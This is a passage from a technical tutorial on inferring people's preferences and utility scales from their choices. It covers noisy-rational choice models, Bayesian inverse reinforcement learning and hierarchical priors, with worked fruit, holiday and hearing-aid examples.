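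Applying a rule afresh to each decision also leads to circular choices. Suppose a woman is equally likely to be in any of three states of mind. In the first, she ranks apples above bananas and bananas above cherries. In the second, the order is banana, cherry, apple, and in the third it is cherry, apple, banana. When only two fruits are on offer, either rule makes the gap in utility between them the same size in all three states, so she should take the fruit that ranks higher in two of the three. She would choose an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. MacAskill and colleagues prove that every statistical rule of this kind leads to such cycles.

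They therefore prefer to set the scale once, across all the decisions a person might face. This also allows a decision to be trivial under one theory and very important under another. But it requires a probability for each set of options she might face, and they admit that in practice she will often have little idea where her current options fall in that distribution.

Their main objection to equal ranges concerns theories that sort almost everything into two classes. Suppose Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the remaining 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. She could save her family by lying to a murderer at her door. With equal ranges, lying is as bad under the second theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is under the first, so she should tell the truth.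 Equal variances give less weight to theories like the second.

MacAskill and colleagues also argue for equal variances from a principle of "equal say", that theories with the same probability should have the same influence. They treat each utility function as a point in space, with one coordinate for each option, and measure its influence by its distance from the nearest function that values all options equally. With ordinary straight-line distance, equal influence requires equal variances. They acknowledge that other ways of measuring distance lead to other rules, including equal ranges. A second argument, based on how much a small increase in a theory's probability improves the result by that theory's standards, also favours equal variances.

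Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* reaches a different ranking by checking five rules against four further conditions. Equal range is the only rule that meets them all. Equal variance fails two, including the condition that listing an equivalent strategy twice should make no difference. Armstrong had long favoured a third approach, equalising the gap between the best option and the average one. This gap is the utility that someone who knew nothing about her own utility function would expect to gain by discovering it, if she would otherwise choose at random. But in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* Armstrong worries that choosing at random is not well defined.

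Giving each candidate equal say is harder to justify for tastes than for moral theories, and even for moral theories it is open to dispute. MacAskill and colleagues mention the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. Likewise, nobody is wronged if the hypothesis that a woman loves bananas has little influence on what she eats. She may also believe that she either slightly prefers apples or strongly prefers bananas. If these were the only two fruits, giving both hypotheses equal ranges would erase the difference in strength. The rules are easier to defend as conventions for cases where there is no fact about the common scale, a use that MacAskill and colleagues also allow.

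### Can behaviour fix the scale?

People who are unsure of their tastes reveal something about the scale when they decide whether to try something new. *Preference discovery and experimentation* (Cooke, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who knows what buses are like but has never used Uber, and thinks she will probably prefer the bus. If she will walk to work tomorrow regardless, she takes the bus today. If she will face the same choice again, she may take an Uber today to find out whether she likes it. An observer who sees her switch can infer that she is uncertain about her tastes.

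The lunch example shows how much more the observer can infer. Let p be the woman's probability that she would prefer bananas to apples, g the amount she would gain from each banana if so, and l the amount she would lose if not. If she can learn which she prefers from one banana and has n lunches ahead, starting with a banana gains her png and loses her (1 − p)l on average. She should try one if n is greater than (1 − p)l/(pg). With the earlier numbers, this threshold is (0.5 × 0.6)/(0.5 × 0.4) = 1.5.

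A second woman thinks there is only a 25% chance that she would prefer bananas, but that she would gain 1.2 from each if she did. She would still lose 0.6 if she didn't. Her threshold is (0.75 × 0.6)/(0.25 × 1.2), which is also 1.5, so the two women behave identically however many lunches they have. The observer learns the combined effect of probability and stakes, but not how much each contributes.

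Richer choices have the same limit. A diner who books a restaurant months ahead may prefer a menu with both fish and steak to a menu with only one, which suggests that she doesn't know which she will want. In an early model of such choices by the economist David Kreps, many different sets of possible tastes could explain the same preferences among menus. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001) solves this problem by including lotteries on the menus. If each possible taste satisfies the expected utility conditions, choices among these menus reveal an essentially unique set of tastes.

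Preferences over menus do not directly reveal how probable each taste is. In the simplest version of the model, a menu's value is a weighted sum, over all tastes, of the utility of its best item under each taste. Doubling the utilities under one taste and halving its weight leaves the value of every menu unchanged.

Cooke obtains meaningful probabilities by assuming that the same two outcomes are best and worst under every taste, with utilities of 1 and 0. Bets could also measure these probabilities, but nobody else can check whether Alice enjoyed her ride, so she could report whichever reaction paid more. An observer could also look up what share of first-time passengers like Uber and use it as Alice's probability. This would reveal her stakes only if her beliefs matched the statistics.

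An adviser who accepts Alice's starting beliefs can update on new evidence without the missing information, by multiplying the ratio of her loudnesses by the likelihood ratio. But an adviser who thinks her starting probabilities were wrong can't correct them without knowing how much of each loudness comes from probability and how much from stakes.

An observer learns even less about the common scale by watching someone who already knows her own utility function, because she makes every choice using that function alone. If it is θ₂, she picks decision 1 whether its utility is 1 or 3, and tripling the utilities doesn't change her choices among lotteries either. The likelihood ratio between the original and tripled utilities is therefore 1, however many choices the observer sees. Her choices may eventually reveal which θ is true, and then the common scale no longer matters. But an assistant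 that has to act before then must weigh θ₁ against θ₂, and her choices provide no evidence about which scale to use.

The assistant could use money as a common unit. Suppose the person it is helping would pay up to £20 to get decision 2 instead of decision 1 if θ₁ were true, and up to £10 to get decision 1 instead of decision 2 if θ₂ were true. If θ₁ and θ₂ are equally likely, the assistant should choose decision 2, provided that a pound is worth the same to her under both. Her behaviour can provide evidence for the two prices but not for that assumption. Models in which people choose more reliably when more is at stake don't avoid the problem, because in those models a larger utility scale has the same effect on choices as less noise.

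## From observed choices to beliefs about utility

An observer who wants to learn someone's tastes from her choices needs a choice model, which gives the probability of each choice under each candidate utility function. In the office kitchen, the observer simply assumed that people take the fruit they like 80% of the time. Most researchers calculate such percentages from the utilities, using noisy rationality:

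P(c|θ) = exp(β u(c|θ)) / Σ exp(β u(c′|θ)).

Here exp(x) means e^x, with e about 2.718, and the sum runs over all the options c′. β sets how reliably the person takes the best option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows, her chance of taking the best option approaches 100%. With two options, only the gap between their utilities matters, and she takes the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β × gap)).

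### Watching a colleague choose fruit

Suppose the observer sets β to 1 and starts with even odds on two hypotheses. If the colleague prefers bananas, a banana has a utility of 1 and an apple 0. If she prefers apples, the utilities are reversed. She then takes her preferred fruit with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%, and the other with probability 27%. The ratio of these probabilities is e, so each banana she takes multiplies the odds that she prefers bananas by e, and each apple divides them by e.

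| Choices so far | Odds on "prefers bananas" | Probability | Chance that she takes a banana next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| One banana | 2.7 | 73% | 61% |
| Two bananas | 7.4 | 88% | 68% |
| Three bananas | 20.1 | 95% | 71% |
| Three bananas, then an apple | 7.4 | 88% | 68% |

The last column averages the two hypotheses' predictions, weighted by the probability of each. After three bananas, it is 0.95 × 0.73 + 0.05 × 0.27 = 0.71. It can never exceed 0.73, because in this model even a banana lover takes an apple 27% of the time. So an observer who is almost certain of her taste can still often be wrong about her next snack.

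The model treats her choices as independent given θ, which can overstate the evidence. If she bought three bananas on Monday and is eating them one at a time, the observer has seen one decision, but the model counts each banana as a separate one.

### Where the formula comes from

Economists derive the formula by assuming that a person's utility for each option varies from one occasion to the next, and that she always chooses the option with the highest utility at the time. The distribution of this variation determines the choice model, as Benavoli (2024) explains in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*. A Gumbel distribution, which is a slightly lopsided bell curve, gives the formula above, which statisticians call the logit, while a normal distribution gives a similar model called the probit.

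*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the same formula for a person who settles for options that are good enough. Suppose an observer knows only how far her choices fall short of the best ones on average. Of all the patterns of choice with that shortfall, the formula gives the one with the highest entropy, which spreads the probabilities as evenly as the shortfall allows and so adds no further assumptions. A smaller shortfall means a larger β. In the fruit example, the colleague gets 0.73 on average, a shortfall of 0.27.

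Neither derivation shows that people choose this way, and the formula makes some implausible predictions. If the colleague likes apples and bananas equally, it predicts that she takes a banana half the time. Adding a second, identical banana to the bowl raises this to two thirds, although nothing she cares about has changed. The formula also makes large mistakes almost impossible. With β = 1 and a utility gap of 10, she would take the wrong fruit about once in 22,000 choices, and people surely make such mistakes more often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a variant in which people follow the formula 90% of the time and otherwise choose at random. With two options, a single choice can then change the odds between two hypotheses about her preferences by at most a factor of 19.

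### Strong preferences or careful choices

In the formula, β and utility appear only as a product. Someone with β = 1 and a utility gap of 2 between bananas and apples takes bananas 88% of the time, and so does someone with β = 2 and a gap of 1. The first has a stronger preference and the second chooses more carefully, but we can't tell them apart however many choices we observe. *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory, therefore sets this parameter to 1, with a warning that "not identifiable" does not mean "not existing".

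Choices can still reveal the relative sizes of utility gaps if β stays the same. If a woman takes bananas over apples 73% of the time and apples over cherries 88% of the time, the second gap is twice the first, provided she takes equal care over both choices. Giving every candidate utility function the same β makes a similar assumption about their common scale, because it measures all of them in units of noise, so a woman who loves bananas but chooses in a hurry would seem to prefer them only mildly.

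To estimate β, the observer has to fix the size of the gap. The fruit example sets it to 1 under both hypotheses. If she starts with even odds on β = 1 and β = 3, then three bananas and an apple move the odds to about 2.9 to 1 in favour of β = 1, because a more careful chooser would have been less likely to switch.

Another method is to give people a goal whose utilities the observer already knows. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, did this with four randomly chosen reward functions and asked for feedback five times on each. They picked the β that made the answers most probable and used it to learn an unknown reward function. In simulations, this worked about as well as knowing the true β, and much better than assuming β = 1 when the simulated person was very noisy. For a real person, the method assumes that she pursues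 an assigned goal as reliably as her own.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the colleague prefers apples and her true β is 1, so she takes a banana 27% of the time. After seeing her take one banana, an observer who assumes β = 5 would be more than 99% sure that she prefers bananas. An observer who assumes too low a β learns more slowly but is less likely to become confident in a mistake. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side. Their simulations and a study with people also suggest that fitting β helps when people have systematic biases, even though the formula describes only random errors.

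*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) lets β vary from one choice to the next when training reward models, which score a language model's answers according to what people prefer. For each comparison, another language model estimates the probability that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias. A high estimate brings β close to 0, so the choice has little effect on training. In the main tests, the biased answer was preferred in three quarters of the training data, yet the reward models chose unbiased answers more often than the baselines did.

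This approach depends on another model to identify which choices are biased. It also discards evidence. A low β for the smoker's purchases would stop an assistant from concluding that he values smoking, but it would not help it work out what he does value.

Inferring even the direction of a preference from choices requires assumptions about noise, as Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) show in *Time Will Tell*. Suppose that on 60% of days the colleague would enjoy a banana more than an apple, by 1 unit, and on the other 40% she would enjoy the apple more, by 2 units. She usually takes a banana, but on average an apple is worth 0.2 units more to her. The logit formula excludes this case because its noise is symmetric.

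Alós-Ferrer et al. propose using response times, since people tend to decide faster when one option is much better. In this example, the colleague would take apples quickly and bananas slowly. If she is instead slower when she takes apples, the observer can conclude, without knowing the shape of the noise, that she prefers bananas. The exact condition is that, if she takes bananas with probability p, the share of her apple choices made within any time t must be at most p/(1 − p) times the share of her banana choices made within t.

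*ResponseRank* (2025) similarly uses response times as a signal of preference strength for training reward models. But response times separate β from the utility scale only if the observer also knows exactly how a utility gap translates into seconds.

### Do people infer preferences this way?

In *Learning Structured Preferences*, Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum tested whether people's guesses about others' preferences match this kind of inference. In one scenario, John chose a holiday with 3 beach days and 4 cruise days over one with 4 beach days and 2 cruise days. This year he can have 5 days of each, or 8 beach days and 2 cruise days.

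John's best choice depends on how the two goods combine. Let a be the number of beach days, b the number of cruise days and w an unknown weight between 0 and 1, with a prior that favours values near the middle. The table shows what an observer should conclude if John always picks the better holiday.

| How the goods combine | Utility | What last year's choice shows | Chance that 5 and 5 is better |
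|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes, like two brands of cherry soda | wa + (1 − w)b | w is below 0.67 | 68% |
| Cobb–Douglas, where a mixture works best | a^w × b^(1 − w) | w is below 0.71 | 93% |
| Complements, like bicycle frames and wheels | The smaller of wa and (1 − w)b | w is above 0.40 | 100% |

Bergen and colleagues used noisy rationality with β = 15, which makes clear mistakes rare. They showed 480 people a selection of 11 scenarios, with 16 sets of quantities for each, and compared their answers with the model's predictions. The substitutes formula fitted best in all four scenarios about substitutes, with correlations from 0.83 to 0.95. The complements formula fitted best in three of its four scenarios, but the Cobb–Douglas formula fitted best in only one of its three.

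People therefore seem to treat bicycle parts differently from brands of soda. But simple rules of thumb worked about as well as the utility model, so the results don't show that people calculate utilities. In one substitutes scenario, the rule "take the bundle with the most of the better good" had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.93 for the utility model.

### Learning from sequences of actions

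Many actions matter mainly because of what they make possible later. Suppose the colleague leaves her desk through one of two doors and cannot turn back. The left door leads to apples after one step, and the right door leads to bananas after three. A reward loses 10% of its value with each step. If she prefers apples, the left door is worth 0.9 and the right door is worth nothing. If she prefers bananas, the right door is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the left door is worth nothing.

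These numbers are Q-values. The optimal Q-value of an action, written Q*, is the total reward a person can expect if she takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards, with later rewards discounted. Inverse reinforcement learning can use noisy rationality with Q* in place of utility. With β = 1, a banana lover takes the right door 67% of the time and an apple lover 29% of the time. Seeing someone take that door raises the probability that she prefers bananas from 50% to 70%. Seeing her take a banana from a bowl would raise it slightly more.

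*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) puts a prior on the reward function and updates it in this way. The prior can express what the observer knows about the task. If most places probably have almost no reward, a distribution that peaks at zero suits the task. If a few places are goals and the rest are worth little, the prior can concentrate on high and low rewards. Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm is a special case. When the person acts optimally and the observer knows her whole policy (the rule that gives her action in every situation), the algorithm returns the single most probable reward function under one prior that peaks at zero.

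There are usually far too many reward functions to check one by one. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, wanders among them instead:

1. Pick a reward function at random from a grid of possibilities, and find the best policy for it.
2. Pick one of its neighbours on the grid at random.
3. Check whether the current policy is still the best under the new rewards. If it isn't, update it, which usually takes only a few calculations.
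4. Move to the new reward function if its posterior probability is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the new posterior divided by the old one.
5. Record the current reward function and return to step 2.

The share of time the algorithm spends at each reward function approaches that function's posterior probability. With only the two fruit hypotheses and three observed bananas, it would always accept a move from "prefers apples" to "prefers bananas", but would accept the reverse move only about one time in 20. It would therefore spend about 95% of its time on "prefers bananas", which matches the earlier calculation. Step 4 uses only the ratio of two posteriors, so the algorithm never has to add up the probabilities of all the reward functions.

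To act on the result, Ramachandran and Amir average the sampled reward functions and find the best policy for the average. They prove that this policy minimizes expected loss, using the fact that a fixed policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards. The woman buying lunch averaged over her own uncertain tastes in the same way.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, call Ramachandran and Amir's definition of the posterior ad hoc, and probably the approach's weakest point. As printed, the definition treats the sum in the denominator of the choice formula as a constant, although the sum depends on the reward function. In the fruit bowl example, "prefers bananas" has utilities of 1 and 0, and "likes both equally" has utilities of 1 and 1. The numerator for taking a banana is e under both hypotheses, so without the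 denominator, taking a banana favours neither. With the denominator, the probabilities of taking a banana are 73% and 50%, so the choice favours the first hypothesis.

Because β is confounded with the reward scale, Ramachandran and Amir's guarantee that PolicyWalk is fast is also weaker. The guarantee requires the largest possible reward to shrink as the number of states grows. They argue this is hardly a restriction, because multiplying the rewards by a constant afterwards doesn't change the best policy. But if β stays fixed, smaller rewards make the person's choices look closer to random. The guarantee therefore applies to people whose actions reveal less and less about their rewards as the problem grows.

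Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis put a prior on β as well as on the rewards. Their simpler algorithm draws a reward function and a β from the priors and calculates how probable the observed actions would be given that pair. It then moves to the new pair with a probability that depends on how this result compares with the one for the current pair. (The printed algorithm also divides by the prior, which would cancel the prior's effect.) They ran the algorithm for 10,000 steps and discarded the first 2,000.

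Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested their algorithm on simulated demonstrators in random mazes and other random environments, averaging the results over 100 runs. Its policies earned more reward than the demonstrators did, measured by the demonstrators' own reward functions, even when the demonstrators were close to optimal. It can do this because it attributes some actions to noise and doesn't copy them. On average, their implementation of Ramachandran and Amir's method did not outperform the demonstrators. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also suggested adding a hyperprior for a population of agents, the subject of the next section.

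### Utilities without a fixed formula

So far, the observer has known the form of the utility function and had to learn only a few numbers. With a Gaussian process, the observer can learn the function without knowing its form. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which the utilities of any finite set of options have a joint normal distribution. The observer chooses a kernel, a rule that sets how strongly the utilities of two options are correlated given their features.

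Suppose the options are bananas of different ripeness. The utilities of a four-day-old and a five-day-old banana each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the kernel gives them a correlation of 0.8. If the observer learned that the first had a utility of 1, her estimate for the second would rise to 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6. For a green banana whose correlation with the first is 0.1, the estimate would rise only to 0.1 and remain almost as uncertain as before. Estimated utility can therefore rise towards perfect ripeness and fall again without anyone specifying the shape of the curve in advance.

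In practice, the observer sees only comparisons, and uses the logit or probit to turn differences in utility into probabilities of each choice. The posterior is then no longer Gaussian. Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani, who introduced the method in 2005, approximated the posterior with a Gaussian. Benavoli and colleagues later found an efficient way to sample from the exact posterior in the probit case. Computing time normally grows with the cube of the amount of data, but approximations can make the growth roughly linear.

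The extra flexibility doesn't separate β from the utility scale. Doubling the standard deviation of every utility and halving β leaves the probability of every set of choices unchanged.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning since 2025

The sampling methods of 2007 and 2011 could handle only small problems, partly because they had to plan again for each reward function. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) avoid this by learning a distribution over the Q-values and calculating the rewards from them. The reward for an action is its Q-value minus the discounted value of the best continuation. In the two-door example, the right door is worth 0.729 to a banana lover, and after one step the rest of the walk is worth 0.81. The first step therefore has a reward of 0.729 − 0.9 × 0.81 = 0, as it should, because she hasn't reached the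 bananas yet.

QVIRL, the method developed by Bajgar and colleagues, uses a neural network to give the mean and uncertainty of each Q-value, with a Gaussian process for continuous environments. It adjusts a distribution of a mathematically convenient form until it approximates the posterior, rather than sampling. Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL with a slow but accurate sampler and an earlier fast method, AVRIL, on 100 random grids of 64 squares. Each method was given five demonstrations of five steps.

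| Method | True rewards inside the 90% intervals | Performance of the learned policy (random = 0, optimal = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow sampler | 89% | 75 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 71 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22 |

A 90% interval should contain the true value 90% of the time, so QVIRL's uncertainty was about right and AVRIL was badly overconfident. QVIRL is also the first Bayesian method to learn rewards from raw pixels. On the video game Pong, it scored 19.7, compared with 20.0 for a leading method that doesn't measure its uncertainty. On Space Invaders, QVIRL scored 701 and the other method scored 740.

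The demonstrators in the grids and video games were simulated agents that followed noisy rationality. The results show that Bayesian inference can now work at this scale when the choice model is right, but not whether the intervals would be accurate for human demonstrators.

### False beliefs and temptation

People also make mistakes that more data will not average out. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) builds two kinds into the choice model. A person may have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. She may also discount the future hyperbolically, valuing a reward d steps away at only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures her impatience. If k = 1 and each step is a day, she prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

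Suppose she is walking to lunch, with a doughnut shop 5 steps away and a vegetarian café 7 steps away on the same road. Each meal brings some enjoyment on arrival and a further benefit or harm one step later. Again, k = 1.

| | On arrival | One step later | Value from the start | Value at the doughnut shop's door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnut | 3 | −1 | 0.36 | 2.50 |
| Café | 1 | 3 | 0.46 | 1.08 |

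A woman sets off for a café but goes into a doughnut shop when she passes it on the way. Evans and colleagues call her naive if she doesn't foresee this. A sophisticated person with the same tastes would foresee it and take a longer route that avoids the shop. An observer who allows only for random noise in people's choices would struggle to explain either walk. If the observer also allows for temptation, each walk suggests that the person values the café more than the doughnut shop.

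Evans and colleagues infer the person's utilities, beliefs, impatience, degree of noise and type all at once. In one example, someone eats at the doughnut shop twice and the café once, taking the long way round to reach the café. Their model gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café, while a model without temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts.

They then asked people to interpret the same kinds of walks. In the first experiment, 120 people rated explanations after seeing evidence that the walker liked the café, and they gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing that evidence. The three leading kinds of explanation were the same for these people and the model, with false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation in both. In the third, 50 people judged the walker after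 she had two doughnut lunches and one café lunch, and 54% thought she preferred the café. With a margin of error of 7 percentage points, this result is compatible with an even split.

The experiments show that people consider explanations like these, but not that the explanations are correct, since nobody knew what an actual walker wanted. Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human judgement. They also assume that undiscounted utility represents what the person really prefers, which is plausible for the smoker, but his choices alone can't confirm it. Definite conclusions can be drawn from the model because it includes only a few specified biases. Inferring preferences is harder for an observer who knows nothing about how a person plans, a problem covered in a later section.

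### What decisions under uncertainty reveal

If we assume people are noisily rational, we can infer how strong their preferences are from how often they make mistakes. Someone who never makes mistakes can still reveal how strong her preferences are by taking risks, as the traveller did with her lottery.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) works out how much an observer can learn from risky decisions. In one example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treatment has an expected loss of c(1 − q) and doing nothing has an expected loss of (1 − c)q, so the doctor should treat when q is at least c.

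A doctor who treats patients at 15% risk but not at 5% must have a c between the two. If every case were obvious, with q always 0 or 1, all doctors would make the same decisions whatever their c, and we could learn nothing about c by watching them.

Laidlaw and Russell prove that ln(2/δ)/(pε) decisions are enough to estimate c to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where p is the density of patients whose risk is close to the threshold. If risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% probability. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, the bound rises to 738.

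Their results also cover some doctors who make systematic mistakes, such as one who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer doesn't know which information the doctor ignores, she can still learn c under further conditions. But the number of decisions she needs then grows roughly with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the error takes about four times as many decisions.

The observer also has to know the true risks, and the doctor has to judge them correctly from the information she uses. Suppose a doctor has a c of 0.2 but believes every patient's risk is twice its true value. She will treat patients once their true risk reaches 10%, and the observer will conclude that her c is 0.1. The same difficulty arose with Alice and her first Uber, where the observer could not separate probabilities from stakes.

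## Learning the prior from many people or tasks

So far, the observer has had to assume a prior over θ, such as even odds that a colleague prefers bananas. If she has watched other people choose, she can learn the prior from them. This requires the second added level, the distribution over φ.

Write yᵢ for person i's choices and θᵢ for her utility parameter. For N people, the joint model is

P(φ, θ₁, …, θ_N | y₁, …, y_N) ∝ P(φ) ∏ P(θᵢ|φ) P(yᵢ|θᵢ),

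where ∏ multiplies over all the people and ∝ means "is proportional to". Rossi and Allenby, in *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing*, describe this as a likelihood with two stages of priors.

In this model, people's tastes are independent given φ, so an observer learns about one person by watching another only while unsure of φ.

### From one colleague to another

Suppose the observer thinks the share of banana people in an office is equally likely to be 80% or 20%. As before, banana people take a banana 80% of the time and apple people take one 20% of the time. Her colleague Ann takes a banana.

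The chance of this was 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 if the share is 80%, and 0.32 if the share is 20%. The probability that most of the office prefers bananas therefore rises from 50% to 68%. The probability that Ann is a banana person rises to 80%. The observer has never seen Ben choose anything, but the probability that he is a banana person is now 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2, or 61%.

If ten colleagues each take a banana, the probability that Ben prefers bananas rises to almost 80%, and more colleagues doing the same can't raise it above 80%. The observer is nearly certain that 80% of people prefer bananas, and only Ben's own choices can show whether he is one of the other 20%. If he now takes an apple, the probability falls to about 50%. An observer who had ignored the colleagues and started from even odds would be 80% sure that he prefers apples.

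### Partial pooling

The same thing happens with numerical measurements. Imagine that an office canteen asks people to rate how much they like spicy food. Their true tastes have a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², so φ consists of these two numbers. Each rating equals the person's true taste plus noise with variance σ². If a woman gives n ratings with an average of ȳ, the posterior density of her taste is proportional to

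exp(−(θ − μ)²/2τ²) × exp(−n(ȳ − θ)²/2σ²).

This is largest where (θ − μ)/τ² = n(ȳ − θ)/σ². Solving for θ gives the estimate

wȳ + (1 − w)μ, with w = nτ²/(nτ² + σ²).

The detergent shopper used the same formula to weigh her experience of a brand against her initial guess. Here, the population mean replaces that guess.

Suppose the population mean is 0, each rating has a noise variance of 4, and the woman's ratings average 2.

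| Her ratings | Variance between people | Weight on her own average | Estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 36 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.45 |

The estimate would be 2 in every row without pooling, and 0 with complete pooling, which treats everyone as identical. More ratings move the estimate towards her own average. In the last row, people hardly differ, so a true taste of 2 would be four standard deviations from the mean. Noise is therefore a better explanation for most of her high average.

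Other people's ratings also show how much to pool. Suppose each rating has a noise variance of 4 and everyone gives four ratings. Noise alone then gives people's averages a variance of 4/4 = 1. If the averages have a variance of 2, real differences between people account for the other 1, but if the variance is 1.25, they account for only 0.25 and the estimates should be pooled more. Rossi and Allenby call it adaptive shrinkage when the data set the amount of pooling in this way.

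With only three or four people, the variance of their averages is a poor estimate of τ². A full hierarchical model accounts for this uncertainty by averaging over plausible values of φ. Empirical Bayes, a common shortcut, picks a single value of φ and treats it as correct.

### People with unusual tastes

Partial pooling makes estimates more accurate on average, but not for everyone. Consider a case where the between-person variance is 1 and each person gives four ratings, whose average has an expected squared error of 1. The pooled estimate lies halfway between that average and the population mean. This reduces the error from noise to 0.25 but adds a squared bias of θ²/4, where θ is the person's true distance from the population mean. The total error, 0.25 + θ²/4, averages 0.5 across people, but it exceeds 1 for anyone more than √3 (about 1.73) from the mean.

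The expected squared error exceeds 1 for anyone whose true taste is more than 1.73 from the mean, about 8% of the population. For someone whose true taste is 3, the error is 2.5 and the typical estimate is 1.5. She would need to give 36 ratings for the typical estimate to reach 2.7.

The shape of the population distribution matters too. Rossi and Allenby warn that a normal distribution pulls outliers strongly towards the centre, even when the estimated variance is large. This helps if the outliers are mostly noise, but it can hide a population that is split into groups with different preferences.

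For example, half the office might love spicy food and half might hate it, with tastes centred on 2 and −2 and a variance of 0.25 within each camp. A single normal distribution would have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4.25. If a man's four ratings average 1, using that distribution as the prior gives an estimate of 0.8 for his taste, although almost nobody's true taste is near that value. A mixture of two normal distributions gives a 96% chance that he loves spicy food and an estimate of 1.7.

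Rossi and Allenby recommend mixtures of this kind. But a mixture still favours common tastes over rare ones. If only 5% of the office loved spicy food, the same four ratings would give just a 56% chance that the man was one of them. If he is lukewarm, the mixture moves the estimate of his taste further from the truth than the single normal distribution does.

A simpler version gives everyone in a segment exactly the same preferences. Rossi and Allenby report the criticisms that it is implausible for a market to consist of a few groups of identical people, and that such a model cannot represent anyone more extreme than the most extreme segment.

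### Patients, shoppers and hearing aids

Chajewska and Koller used a mixture model for their data on prenatal testing. Fifty-one women had each valued 22 outcomes, once with gambles and once on a visual scale. The two methods are known to give very different numbers, so Chajewska and Koller analysed them separately. They tried models with one, two and three groups of women, and three groups fitted best in both cases. But three was the most they tried, and they did not think they had enough data to reveal the true structure of the women's preferences.

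The model can also break utility into parts differently for each group, so an interviewer has to ask fewer questions. In one of their examples, an outcome has four attributes with three possible values each, making 81 outcomes. If utility is the sum of one part that depends on the first attribute, one that depends on the second and third, and one that depends on the third and fourth, then 17 numbers determine all 81 utilities.

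Chajewska and Koller also suggest using the population to spot women whose answers are very improbable, and asking them more questions in case they were tired or made a mistake. This seems a good way to treat people with unusual tastes, because if a woman meant her first answers, the extra ones give her own data more weight relative to the population's.

Market researchers adopted hierarchical models in the early 1990s and had published more than 50 papers using them by the time *Perspectives Based on 10 Years of HB in Marketing Research* (Allenby and Rossi, 2003) appeared. Market researchers have data on many people but very little on each. Rossi and Allenby note that household purchase records rarely contain more than 20 observations per household for any one type of product.

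Many households never buy some of the brands. When a household has never bought a brand, lowering that brand's utility always improves the logit's fit to the household's choices, so the best-fitting utility is minus infinity. A prior learned from other households keeps the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends largely on the prior, including its assumed shape.

To fit these models, researchers often use a Gibbs sampler, which repeats two steps:

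1. For each person, draw a θ from its distribution given her own choices and the current φ.
2. Draw a new φ given everyone's current θ, as if the θs were data.

After many rounds, the draws approximate the joint posterior. Step 2 passes information from individuals to the population, and step 1 passes it back to each person.

Train (2012), in *Bayesian Procedures*, credits Greg Allenby and Peter Lenk with some of the first work applying Bayesian methods to the mixed logit, a version of the logit in which tastes vary between people. Revelt and Train, in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, use a non-Bayesian method. They estimate the distribution of tastes from all households' choices of electricity supplier, then work out each household's tastes from that distribution and the household's own choices. Huber and Train (2000), in *On the Similarity of Classical and Bayesian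 Estimates of Individual Mean Partworths*, found that the two approaches give similar estimates for individuals.

Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes (2009) directly tested a learned prior in *Multi-Task Preference Learning with an Application to Hearing-Aid Personalization*. They used data from 14 people with normal hearing and 18 with impaired hearing, and treated the two groups separately. Each person had compared 576 pairs of sounds, processed with different hearing-aid settings, and said which sound in each pair was better. Birlutiu and colleagues left out one person at a time, learned a prior from the rest of the group, and used it to predict that person's choices.

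Their algorithm alternates between estimating each person's tastes under the current prior and updating the prior. The new mean is the average of the individual estimates. The new variance is essentially the variance of those estimates plus the average uncertainty about each person. The uncertainty has to be added because the estimates have been pulled toward the mean, so they vary less than people's actual tastes. In the spicy food example with four ratings and τ² = 1, the estimates have a variance of only 0.5 across people, and the uncertainty about each person adds the other 0.5, which gives the correct total of 1.

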